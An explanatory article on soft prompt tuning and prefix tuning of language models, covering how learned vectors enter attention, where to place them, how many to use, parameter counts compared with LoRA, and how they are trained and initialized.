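# Soft Prompt Tuning and Prefix Tuning of Language Models

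## What soft prompts and prefixes are

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors placed before a language model's input, where a user would otherwise write instructions in words. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, sets the numbers in these vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. Prompt tuning learns vectors only at the model's input layer, while prefix tuning learns a set for every layer. The techniques appeared in 2020 and 2021 as ways to adapt a large model to a particular task using few resources. Researchers have since also tried using them to make models refuse harmful requests.

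### How a language model gets from text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token is usually longer than a letter and no longer than a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 100,000 of them (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). Each token has its own column in a large table of numbers, the embedding matrix. This column is the token's embedding, which in Llama 3, for example, is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The text "name: Starbucks, type: coffee shop" therefore enters the network as about ten vectors. The rest of the computation uses only vectors and doesn't depend on whether they came from the embedding matrix, so a soft prompt can supply vectors that didn't.

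The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer the positions exchange information by attention. Three weight matrices turn the vector $h_s$ at position $s$ into a query $q_s$, a key $k_s$ and a value $v_s$. The layer then compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at the positions up to $t$, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and takes the weighted sum of the values:

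$$\text{out}_t=\sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s,\qquad a_{t,\cdot}=\mathrm{softmax}(q_t\cdot k_s)$$

Real models also rescale the scores and run several such computations in parallel, but this doesn't affect the explanation below. In GPT-type models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Earlier keys and values therefore stay the same while the model produces its answer, so the software stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them. The cache can grow large. *PrefillOnly* (2025), a paper on software for running language models, gives its size as about 12 GB for a 100,000-token request to Llama-3.1-8B. Two requests that begin with the same text can share the part of the cache for that text.

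After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software writes an answer by drawing a token, appending it to the text and repeating the procedure.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For language models, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, summed over the tokens. A correct token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. A backward pass through the network computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each trainable number changes. The optimizer then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The same backward pass can compute a gradient for a vector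 at the input, so training can change that vector instead of the model's weights.

### Methods that change the network

Take a task that Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, used to explain their method. The input is a small data table written out as text, "name: Starbucks, type: coffee shop", and the wanted output is the sentence "Starbucks serves coffee." A developer has some thousands of such pairs and a pretrained model that has never seen the task. One line of notation from *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for adapting models, covers most of the options:

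$$\Phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\Phi} L(D;\{\Theta,\Phi\})$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $L$ is the loss, $\Theta$ is the frozen pretrained weights, and $\Phi$ is the trainable parameters. The methods differ in what $\Phi$ contains.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the model, including the embedding and attention matrices, using gradients computed from the training pairs. The fine-tuned model can then take a table about Starbucks, with no prefix before it, and generate the description. Training produces a second model as large as the original.

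Adapters are small new layers placed between a model's existing layers. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a design in which training changes only the adapters and the original weights stay fixed. The vectors for the Starbucks table pass through both the frozen layers and the adapters, which shrink each vector to fewer numbers and then expand it again.

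LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a correction to existing weight matrices. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $W_0+BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide, and trains only $B$ and $A$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. If the developer applies LoRA to the query matrices, each token of the Starbucks table gets a slightly different query than in the original model, and so attends to slightly different places. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ permanently, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

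### Methods that change what stands before the input

All three of these methods change the function that the network applies to its input. The alternative is to keep the function fixed and change the input. Li and Liang use a small example to explain why this might work. Putting "Barack" in the context can make a model produce the word "Obama". Context changes the probabilities of the words that follow, and perhaps some context can shift them towards a whole task.

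A hard prompt is a context written in ordinary text. The developer writes "Summarize the following table in one sentence" before the Starbucks table, perhaps with a few finished examples. The words become tokens, the tokens become their usual embeddings, and the frozen model continues the text without further training. Li and Liang found in preliminary experiments that GPT-2 and BART, both from 2019, failed on such instructions, and that only the much larger GPT-3 could use them.

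A soft prompt takes the same position in the sequence as a text prompt, but its vectors don't have to belong to real words. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, calls such prompts "continuous prompts". Each position in a soft prompt is a virtual token. No text corresponds to a virtual token, so users can't type it into a chat window and need software that feeds vectors directly into the model.

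Prompt tuning is the simplest version. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) represents the embedded input as a matrix $X_e$ with one row per token, and the soft prompt as a matrix $P_e$ with one row per virtual token. The model processes the stacked matrix $[P_e;X_e]$ as usual. With five virtual tokens, the input for the Starbucks table grows from about ten vectors to about fifteen. The frozen attention matrices compute queries, keys and values for all of them, and the positions that hold the table attend to the five in front of them.

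During training, the model predicts "Starbucks serves coffee." token by token, and the loss measures its error. The gradient passes from the loss back through every frozen layer to the input, but the optimizer updates only the five vectors. The model then processes the next table in the training set with the same five vectors, slightly improved. At the end, the developer has one small matrix to use with every table.

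Prefix tuning intervenes at every layer. There are no extra embeddings at the input. Each attention layer instead receives its own learned keys $p^K_1,\dots,p^K_m$ and values $p^V_1,\dots,p^V_m$, and the sum from above becomes

$$\text{out}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{m} b_{t,j}\,p^V_j+\sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

where one softmax over all the match scores produces both sets of weights. When the model processes the token "coffee" in the Starbucks table, the query at that position meets the $m$ learned keys as well as the keys of the table so far, and some of the learned values flow into the result. All the weights together still add up to one, so whatever share goes to the virtual tokens comes out of the share for the table. Training changes only the learned keys and values, in all layers at once. In effect a prefix is a set of ready-made entries for the key-value cache, as if the model had already processed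 some earlier text, except that no such text need exist.

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning are more similar than their definitions suggest. In a GPT-type model, the virtual tokens of prompt tuning come before the input and cannot attend to it, so their keys and values in the higher layers are the same for every input, as in prefix tuning. But prefix tuning sets these keys and values freely, whereas prompt tuning is limited to those that the frozen network can compute from some set of vectors at the input layer. This is one way to understand Li and Liang's claim that learning at all layers is more expressive than learning at the input layer alone. Lester and colleagues used T5 models, in which the encoder's attention runs in both directions. The virtual tokens can therefore attend to the input, and their representations in the higher layers adapt to it. Lester and colleagues count this as an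 advantage of prompt tuning over fixed activations at every layer.

Papers use these terms inconsistently, which can mislead anyone who compares results. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) reserves "soft prompts" for vectors at the input and contrasts them with prefix tuning. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), on reinforcement learning for reasoning, uses the term "prefix tuning" in describing its method, but its vectors enter only at the input layer, which makes it prompt tuning. Where the vectors enter is a more reliable guide than the label. Below, "soft prompt" refers to the whole family.

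### Where the idea came from

The immediate background was GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this model, with 175 billion weights, could perform many tasks without gradient updates, given only a description and typically 10 to 100 worked examples in its input. This made frozen models attractive again, but it also exposed weaknesses of hard prompts. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so most of a large training set could not fit. The effects of wording were also hard to predict. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested a smaller model, BERT, on naming the country where a place is located. Adding the word "In" before the blank raised the share of correct answers from 31 to 51 percent.

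One response was to search for the words automatically. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the gradient at each prompt position to estimate which vocabulary tokens would most raise the probability of the right answer, tested the top candidates, and kept the best one. For judging whether a film review is positive, it found "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Placed after the review, this prompt beat a sensible one that the researchers had written by hand. If the best words make no sense to a reader, there is little reason to restrict the prompt to words. AutoPrompt used a gradient in embedding space to choose among existing tokens, while soft prompt tuning uses the gradient to adjust the prompt's embeddings directly.

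Several groups took this step at almost the same time. Qin and Eisner submitted *Learning How to Ask* (2021) in November 2020. They wanted to find out which facts a model holds, so they turned the words of fill-in sentences into trainable vectors. Fixed wording such as "performed until his death in" suits a male singer but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Liu and colleagues had a similar aim. Their method, P-tuning, mixes learned vectors with real words and uses a small extra network to generate the vectors during training. They kept the model frozen when they probed it for facts, but on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, they trained the model's weights together with the prompt, so those results do not show what a soft prompt can do alone.

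*WARP* (Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May, 2021) grew out of research on adversarial inputs. Earlier work had shown that a trained border of pixels around an image can make a network built to recognise everyday objects classify handwritten digits instead. *WARP* applies the same idea to text, training vectors around the sentence and a vector for each possible answer at the output. Li and Liang introduced prefixes at every layer for generating text, and Lester and colleagues then simplified the method to use only input vectors. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) calls Lester and colleagues' method the first to tune the input tokens, but the date of Qin and Eisner's submission contradicts this. Lester and colleagues claim only to be the first to show that input vectors alone can compete with full fine-tuning, given a large enough model.

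The storage demands of fine-tuning gave the technique a use beyond probing facts. Houlsby and colleagues had already complained in 2019 that fine-tuning needs a new model for every task. The problem became much worse with GPT-3. Hu and colleagues put one fine-tuned copy at 350 GB, so a hundred tasks would take about 35 terabytes. Li and Liang, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, and Lester and colleagues all propose keeping one frozen model and storing only a small set of learned vectors for each task.

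The saving is worth having only if the learned vectors can achieve what changing the model's weights would. The early papers tested them on describing tables, summarising, classifying text and recalling facts, for which a pretrained model may already have most of what it needs. Whether a learned prompt can also replace fine-tuning in its other uses is a separate and harder question. Safety is a demanding case, because developers ordinarily fine-tune a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, and some users then work hard to undo the refusals. A few vectors in front of a frozen model would have to produce the same behaviour and maintain it against those users.

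## Choosing where the learned vectors go and how many to use

The effect of a few learned vectors depends mainly on where they enter the network. Placement also determines how many parameters are trained. In the same model, one virtual token can require about a thousand parameters or almost fifty thousand, depending on placement. The number of virtual tokens matters less, and a developer can usually choose it by trying a handful of values.

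### The two basic forms

Prompt tuning stacks its $m$ virtual tokens, the rows of a matrix $P$, on the matrix $X$ of the $n$ embedded input tokens. With embeddings of $d$ numbers, the network receives

$$[P;X]\in\mathbb{R}^{(m+n)\times d}$$

and training adjusts only the $m\times d$ numbers in $P$. The frozen weights then compute the virtual tokens' keys and values, layer by layer.

Prefix tuning leaves this computation out. Li and Liang collect everything that later positions can use from position $i$, meaning the keys and values of all layers, in one long vector, called $H_i$ here. For an ordinary token $z_i$, the network computes $H_i$ from the token and from everything before it. For a prefix position, the software copies a row of a trained matrix:

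$$H_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if } i \text{ is a prefix position}\\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,H_{<i}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$\phi$ stands for the frozen weights and $\theta$ for the trained numbers. The rows of $P_\theta$ are free parameters and affect later positions only through $H_{<i}$. An encoder-decoder model such as BART processes the input in the encoder and writes the output in the decoder, so it has a separate prefix for each.

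### Other places for the vectors

The vectors can also go after the input. Li and Liang call this infix-tuning and order the sequence as $[x;\text{INFIX};y]$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ the output. In the Starbucks example, the table comes first, then the learned keys and values, then the sentence. The vectors still enter at every layer, but tokens in a GPT-type model can't attend to later positions, so the vectors can affect the sentence but not how the model processes the table.

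P-tuning, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in *GPT Understands, Too*, mixes input-layer vectors with the text. If $e(\cdot)$ is the embedding of ordinary tokens, the sequence is

$$\{h_0,\dots,h_i,\;e(x),\;h_{i+1},\dots,h_m,\;e(y)\}$$

with trainable vectors $h$. To make BERT name the capital of Britain, the sequence has three vectors, the word "Britain", three more vectors, the blank, and a last three. For GPT-type models the final three drop out, since nothing after the blank could influence the prediction. On some tasks the developer also keeps a real token at a fixed place. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a question mark after the second sentence made a large difference. The developer therefore has to design a pattern for each task. Lester and colleagues dropped the patterns and put all the vectors in front.

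Despite its name, P-tuning v2 is closer to prefix tuning than to P-tuning. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) put trainable vectors at every layer of a frozen model and describe the method as an adaptation of prefix tuning to language understanding. They made the small extra network that Li and Liang used during training optional, because it helped on some datasets and hurt on others. They also replaced the model's usual word prediction with a small classifier, which they initialized randomly and trained together with the vectors. The classifier made no significant difference to accuracy on four classification tasks, and it allows the model to label every word in a sentence. Because the model then outputs labels instead of text, this design would suit a filter that marks requests as harmful or harmless, but not a prompt that has to change what the model writes.

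### What the 2021 comparisons found

Li and Liang compared three placements on E2E, a dataset of about 50,000 tables of restaurant data paired with descriptions, using the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium. They scored the output with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences the output shares with human-written descriptions. Prefix tuning scored 69.7. Infix tuning scored at most 67.9, with a single position, and vectors at the input layer alone scored at most 62.2, with ten virtual tokens.

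Moving the vectors to after the table thus lowered BLEU by about two points, and restricting them to the input layer lowered it by more than seven. The input-layer version had fewer numbers to train, with 10,240 for ten virtual tokens against 49,152 for the single infix position. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because doubling the length to twenty tokens left BLEU at 61.9, with small gains on most of the other measures. Li and Liang conclude that the input layer alone is not expressive enough.

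In the P-tuning v2 experiments, adding vectors at every layer also improved classification. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, BERT-large answered 67.2 percent correctly with vectors only at the input layer and 75.8 percent with vectors at every layer. Liu and colleagues also tried adding vectors to only some of BERT-large's 24 layers. For the same number of layers, vectors near the output always worked better than vectors near the input. In the test of whether one sentence follows from another, using only layers 17 to 24 worked almost as well as using all 24. A developer who wants a smaller prefix could start by removing its lower layers, although this result comes from classification with one small model.

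Li and Liang explain the infix's slightly worse results by noting that a prefix can influence both the input and the output, while an infix can influence only the output. A recent experiment suggests why the difference was so small. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained input-layer vectors to make a model behave like a "teacher", a copy of the same model after reinforcement learning. They then blocked parts of the attention for a mathematics prompt on a version of GPT-OSS-20B, and measured how closely the model's next-token probabilities matched the teacher's. 80 percent of the improvement remained when only the answer positions could attend to the vectors, compared with 33 percent when only the question positions could. Most of the effect therefore came from the answer attending directly to the vectors, which it can also do with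 an infix.

Putting the vectors first is a reasonable default for text, but it isn't always best. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses vectors for a different purpose, to help detect invented answers from a model's internal activations, and found that the beginning of the sequence was the best place in six of nine combinations of model and dataset. Other positions can work better in models that process images as well as text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tested all six orders of image, text and vectors. Placing the vectors between the image and the text worked best on six of eight datasets, and placing them first was best on none. The input to a chat model follows a template with marked places for instructions and questions, and Zhang and colleagues put their vectors inside the system message, where a developer's instructions normally go.

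### Why input-layer vectors work on larger models

Lester and colleagues used only input-layer vectors and still matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE with their largest T5 model. The main difference from Li and Liang's experiment is model size. The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as GPT-2 Medium, and on smaller T5 models the method also fell short of full fine-tuning. The P-tuning v2 experiments showed the same pattern with other models. On BoolQ, input-layer vectors scored 79.7 percent and every-layer vectors 87.0 percent with the 2-billion-parameter GLM, while both scored 88.8 percent with the 10-billion-parameter GLM.

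Lester and colleagues suggest that a larger model needs less signal in its input to produce a given behaviour. An input-layer prompt can presumably also produce a wider range of keys and values in a larger network. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly, and they differed in task as well as model size, since SuperGLUE mostly requires a short label and E2E a whole sentence.

Pretraining also affected how well prompt tuning worked. T5 is pretrained to fill gaps in a text, and its outputs always begin with a special marker. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency, but it is hard to remove with a prompt in front of frozen weights. With the original T5, only two of the five model sizes worked well, and on many tasks the middle sizes never learned to output a valid label. Lester and colleagues therefore trained each T5 model for up to 100,000 more steps on continuing ordinary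 text before freezing it. One round of this training serves every task. The 11-billion-parameter model gave strong results even without it. Today's chat models already continue ordinary text, so developers seldom need this step, but the failure shows that a prompt may not overcome a strong output tendency in a smaller model.

*P-Tuning v2* claims that input-layer vectors also fail on tasks that label each word. On SQuAD 1.1, where the answer is a span of words in a passage, RoBERTa-large had an F1 score of 12.0 with input-layer vectors and 94.4 with vectors at every layer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Yet Lester and colleagues report 94.8 on the same dataset with input-layer vectors. Their T5 model wrote the answer as text, while RoBERTa had to mark where it starts and ends. The failure therefore seems to come from having small models mark the answer's position, not from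 extracting answers in general.

More recent results suggest that the threshold of 10 billion parameters is outdated. Zhang and colleagues trained prompts of 256 input-layer vectors for 23 combinations of model and task in mathematics, programming and multi-step computer work, using models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. In 22 of the combinations, the prompt recovered at least 90 percent of the teacher's gain over the original model. They chose some of the reported checkpoints by their scores on the evaluation benchmarks, which inflates the results. Still, some of the shortfalls of 2021 were clearly due to the small models of the time. Unlike GPT-2, the newer models had already learned to follow instructions before prompt training began.

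### How many virtual tokens

A longer soft prompt has more parameters to train, but adding length soon stops helping. Li and Liang found that performance improved up to a prefix length of 10 for table descriptions and 200 for news summaries, then dropped slightly. Prefixes longer than these had a lower training loss but did slightly worse on the test data, a sign of overfitting. The peaks were not sharp, and Li and Liang used shorter prefixes, with 5 positions for their main result on E2E, a table-description dataset, and 100 for the summaries.

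Lester and colleagues tried prompt lengths of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 virtual tokens at each size of T5. Most models needed more than one token to do well, but the 11-billion-parameter model gave strong results with just one, which contains 4,096 trained numbers. Beyond 20 tokens the gains were marginal, and beyond 100 the larger models became slightly worse. Short prompts also trained faster. On BoolQ, the 11-billion-parameter model came within one percent of its final accuracy after about 21 minutes with one token and almost four hours with 100.

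The best number of positions also depends on the task. With vectors at every layer, Liu and colleagues got their best results with fewer than 20 positions on simple classification and around 100 when the model had to label individual words. On the GPT-OSS mathematics task, Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the number of vectors from 32 to 256 raised the share of the teacher's gain recovered from 90.0 to 93.1 percent.

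One explanation for these limits starts from the attention formula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, rewrite the output of an attention layer at position $t$ as

$$\text{out}_t=(1-\beta_t)\,\text{out}^{0}_t+\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_{t,j}\,p^V_j,\qquad \beta_t=\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_{t,j}$$

where $\text{out}^0_t$ is what the layer would compute from the same queries, keys and values of the text without the prefix, and $\beta_t$ is the total share of attention on the virtual tokens. Suppose all the match scores are equal. Ten virtual tokens then take half of the attention when the input has ten tokens, and about two percent when it has 500. A long prefix before a short input can drown it, and a short prefix before a long input fades.

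Li and Liang's best prefix lengths fit this account well. Their news articles were on average 17 times as long as their tables, and the best prefix for the articles was 20 times as long as the best prefix for the tables. But as they point out, summarising may also be the harder task, in which case it would need more trained numbers regardless of input length. Wang and colleagues found that longer prefixes shift a model's attention pattern further from its original state. This confirms that the prefix's share of attention grows, but it doesn't show that the growth causes the drop in accuracy.

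They also expect the fading to be severe when models write long chains of reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues' results count against this. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer, one of their 256-vector prompts raised a model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 55.9 to 80.9 percent, close to the teacher's 81.8. In practice, the match scores are not equal. Training can give a virtual token a key that many queries match strongly, which keeps its share of the attention large even in a long text. A developer whose prompt must work in long conversations should still test it at that length, because training on 200-token examples may never have required such keys.

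### Counting the trained numbers

In prompt tuning, the number of trained parameters is the number of virtual tokens times the width of an embedding. The largest T5 model has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so five virtual tokens take 20,480 parameters. The 100 tokens that Lester and colleagues usually use take 409,600, or about 0.004 percent of the model's weights.

Each prefix position needs a key and a value in every layer. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each key or value contains 1,024 numbers, so one position requires 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 parameters. Five positions require 245,760 and ten require 491,520, close to the 250,000 and 500,000 that Li and Liang report. These counts exclude the extra network that they used during training and then discarded.

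We can use the same arithmetic to compare prefix tuning with LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 32 layers and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Its keys and values have only 1,024 numbers each, because several of the parallel attention computations share them. Each prefix position therefore takes 32 × 2 × 1,024 = 65,536 numbers. LoRA with rank 16 adds two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, which together contain 16 times the sum of that weight matrix's height and width.

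| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, 20 virtual tokens | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Prefix tuning, 20 virtual tokens | 20 × 65,536 | 1,310,720 |
| LoRA, rank 16, query and value matrices | 32 × 16 × (8,192 + 5,120) | 6,815,744 |

Applying LoRA to every weight matrix, including the feed-forward ones, would raise its trainable parameter count to about 42 million. To match even the smaller LoRA figure, a prefix would need 104 positions and an input-layer prompt 1,664. The prefix length is within the range researchers have used successfully. The input-layer length is far beyond the point where Lester and colleagues saw gains stop, and it would take up 1,664 positions in the model's context. If an input-layer prompt stops improving at around 100 virtual tokens, putting vectors at every layer is a more promising next step than lengthening the prompt.

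## Training the vectors by gradient descent

Training a soft prompt uses the same loop as training a model, except that the optimizer changes only the vectors. This greatly reduces memory use but reduces computation much less, because the whole network still runs forwards and backwards for every batch of examples. The result can depend heavily on the learning rate and the vectors' starting values, especially with a small model or little data.

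### One training step

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts that make open-weight models rate chatbot replies the way human annotators do. One prompt is for rating toxicity from 1 (hate speech, threats) to 5 (polite and respectful). A training example consists of the rating instructions, a customer's message and the chatbot's reply. The correct answer is the average human score, rounded to a whole number.

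The software splits the text into tokens and looks up their embeddings in the frozen embedding matrix. It puts 32 trainable vectors in front of them, and the frozen model processes the whole sequence. The target has only two tokens, for example "4" and a marker that ends the answer. The loss is

$$L(P)=-\log p(y_1\mid P,x)-\log p(y_2\mid P,x,y_1)$$

where $P$ is the soft prompt, $x$ the text, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the two target tokens. The model also makes a prediction at every position of the instructions and the dialogue, but the software leaves these out of the sum. Otherwise the vectors would partly learn to predict what customers write. A safety prompt may need a different loss, but the other steps stay the same.

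The backward pass starts at the loss and works down through the layers. At each layer it uses the frozen weights to compute how the loss depends on that layer's input, until it reaches the 32 vectors at the bottom. In the simplest version, the optimizer then makes the update

$$P\leftarrow P-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial P}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weights take part in computing the gradient but don't change.

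In prefix tuning, each layer has its own trainable keys and values, which receive their gradient when the backward pass reaches that layer. Those in the top layers are therefore close to the loss. The gradient for an input-layer prompt must pass back through every layer. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* makes this point in a comparison with LoRA, which, like prefix tuning, has trainable parameters at every depth. Li and Liang gave avoiding such long-range dependencies as one reason for training a prefix at all layers.

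### What freezing the weights saves

Most of the saving is in memory. The optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for every number it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for training few parameters, gives the rule that each byte of trainable parameters needs one more byte for its gradient and two more for these averages. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 GB at two bytes each, so full fine-tuning adds about 48 GB. For a prompt of 20 virtual tokens in the same model, the vectors, gradients and averages together take less than one megabyte. The developer can also store the frozen weights in fewer bits, and machines sharing a training job exchange far less data.

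The saving in computation is smaller. A training step in full fine-tuning has three parts that take roughly equal computation: the forward pass, the gradients for the activations (the intermediate results in each layer) and the gradients for the weights. A soft prompt makes only the third part unnecessary, which saves about a third of the computation. Li and Liang's training times fit this estimate. One pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix tuning and about 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning. Lialin and colleagues list prompt tuning and prefix tuning among the methods that don't reduce the computation in the backward pass, which slightly understates the saving.

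Most of the memory for activations also remains in use. Sending the gradient back through an attention layer requires the queries, keys, values and attention weights from the forward pass, even when the weight matrices are frozen. This memory grows with the batch size and the length of the text, which the virtual tokens increase slightly. Ladder-Side Tuning, another method in the survey, trains a small separate network alongside the frozen one, so no gradient has to pass through the large model. With T5-Base, it used half as much memory as LoRA and a third as much as full fine-tuning, with slightly lower accuracy. Since LoRA already avoids gradients for the frozen weights, much of its remaining memory use must come from the backward pass, which soft prompts also require.

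A developer who uses a prefix only in the upper layers can skip part of the backward pass. Nothing below the lowest layer with a prefix needs a gradient, so the pass can stop there.

### A worked example with one attention head

A small example shows how the gradient differs for keys and values. Suppose every query, key and value in one attention computation is a single number. The text has two tokens with values 1 and −1, and the prefix has one virtual token with key $p^K=0$ and value $p^V=0$. The query is $q=1$. All match scores are 0, so each of the three positions gets a third of the attention and the output is 0. The correct output is 0.5, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\text{out}-0.5)^2$.

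If $b$ is the virtual token's share of the attention, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p^V}=(\text{out}-0.5)\,b,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p^K}=(\text{out}-0.5)\,b\,(p^V-\text{out})\,q$$

The gradient on the value is the error times the virtual token's share of attention. The gradient on the key has an extra factor, $p^V-\text{out}$, because raising the key moves attention to the virtual token, which pulls the output towards $p^V$. This factor is zero when $p^V$ equals the output, because moving attention to the virtual token then leaves the output unchanged.

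At the start, the gradient on the value is $-0.5\times\tfrac13=-0.167$ and the gradient on the key is 0. A step of size 3 raises the value to 0.5 and leaves the key unchanged, which raises the output to 0.167. The value is now higher than the output, so more attention to the virtual token would raise the output further, and the key gets a gradient of −0.037. The next step changes both the value and the key.

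| | Value $p^V$ | Key $p^K$ | Share of attention | Output | Loss | Gradient on value | Gradient on key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.167 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.056 | −0.111 | −0.037 |
| After step 2 | 0.833 | 0.111 | 0.358 | 0.299 | 0.020 | −0.072 | −0.039 |

Training therefore changes the value first, then adjusts the key to attract more attention once attending to the value reduces the loss. The larger share of attention strengthens the gradient on the value, and a better value in turn favors a key that attracts still more attention. Conversely, a virtual token that receives little attention gets only a small gradient on its value. If the virtual token had started with one percent of the attention, the first gradient on its value would have been about −0.005 instead of −0.167.

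The key and the value began to change at different times because the starting value was 0. With a different starting value, the gradients for both would have been nonzero from the first step. In prompt tuning, the key and the value can't be trained separately, because the frozen matrices compute both from the same input vector. Each update to that vector changes both in every layer.

In *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023) analyzed gradient descent in a somewhat richer model with one attention layer, training the prompt together with an output layer. Some tokens in each input carry information about the correct label, and the rest are mostly noise. They proved that the prompt learns to attend to the informative tokens in the first few steps. But the prompt in their model acts as a query that selects among the input tokens, and they deliberately prevent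 the text from attending to it. The result is therefore more relevant to an encoder like T5's, where virtual tokens can attend to the text, than to a prefix in a GPT-type model, which only supplies keys and values.

### Choosing the starting values

Lester and colleagues compared three ways to initialize an input-layer prompt. The simplest was to draw every number at random between −0.5 and 0.5. The second copied the embeddings of tokens drawn from the 5,000 most common in the vocabulary. The third used the embeddings of the possible answers, such as "true" and "false", and filled the remaining positions with common tokens. Starting from the answers worked best, and starting from random numbers worked worst. The differences were large for small T5 models and disappeared at 11 billion parameters.

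The trained vectors often stay near their starting points. When a virtual token started as an answer word, that word was often still among its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary after training. In prompts with other starting points, virtual tokens also moved towards the answer words, but several usually ended up near the same word. Lester and colleagues suggest that the prompt stores the permitted answers for reference, and that starting from them makes this easier.

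For prefix tuning, Li and Liang initialized the prefix with the keys and values that the frozen model computed for real words. When they had little training data, this worked much better than random starting values, which gave poor and highly variable results. Words related to the task, such as "summarization", did slightly better than unrelated words such as "elephant", but even unrelated words beat random values. Most of the benefit therefore came from starting with keys and values that the model could have produced itself, rather than from the words' meaning.

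An experiment with a model that processes images as well as text suggests that starting from meaningful words can even do harm. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* describes training one to three vectors to find objects in images from a new domain, with ten labelled images for each domain. Starting every vector from the embedding of a single space gave an average score of 12.4 (out of 100) across nine datasets, compared with 9.9 for random values, 9.6 for words describing the task and 9.0 for the names of the objects. The untrained model scored 8.9. The proposed explanation is that a space hardly changes the prompt's meaning, so training starts close to the model's normal behaviour and doesn't first have to undo a disturbance. But these are single runs, and repeating a run with another random seed changed scores by 20 to 28 percent, which is more than the differences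 among the other three starting points.

The best starting values also vary among recent language models. Janusko and colleagues compared random values with the text "Rate the toxicity of the chatbot response on a scale of 1 to 5", repeated until it filled all 32 positions. The text generally worked better for two Llama models, while random values worked slightly better for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption* (2025) reports a similar mix in mathematics, with random values for Llama 3 8B and the text of one solved training problem for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Real text is the safer starting point when the model is small or there are few examples. With a larger model and thousands of examples, trying both takes little more than a second training run.

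### The extra network in prefix tuning

Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable and gave slightly worse results. Preliminary experiments showed it to be very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting values. They therefore trained a smaller matrix $P'$ and a feed-forward network that expands each of its rows into a full prefix position:

$$P_\theta[i,:]=\mathrm{MLP}_\theta(P'_\theta[i,:])$$

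Reparametrization uses a network to compute the prefix from a smaller matrix $P'$, instead of training the prefix directly. For the table description task, each row of $P'$ has 512 numbers, which the network turns into the 49,152 numbers that one prefix position needs in GPT-2 Medium. The gradient passes through the prefix to the network and $P'$, and the optimizer updates both. When training ends, the developer computes the prefix once, saves it, and deletes the network and $P'$. The saved prefix is the same size as one trained directly.

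However, training needs many more parameters than the saved prefix contains. A single matrix that turns 512 numbers into 49,152 has about 25 million weights, a hundred times as many as the five-position prefix that Li and Liang saved for the restaurant tables. This is still small compared with the model's 345 million parameters.

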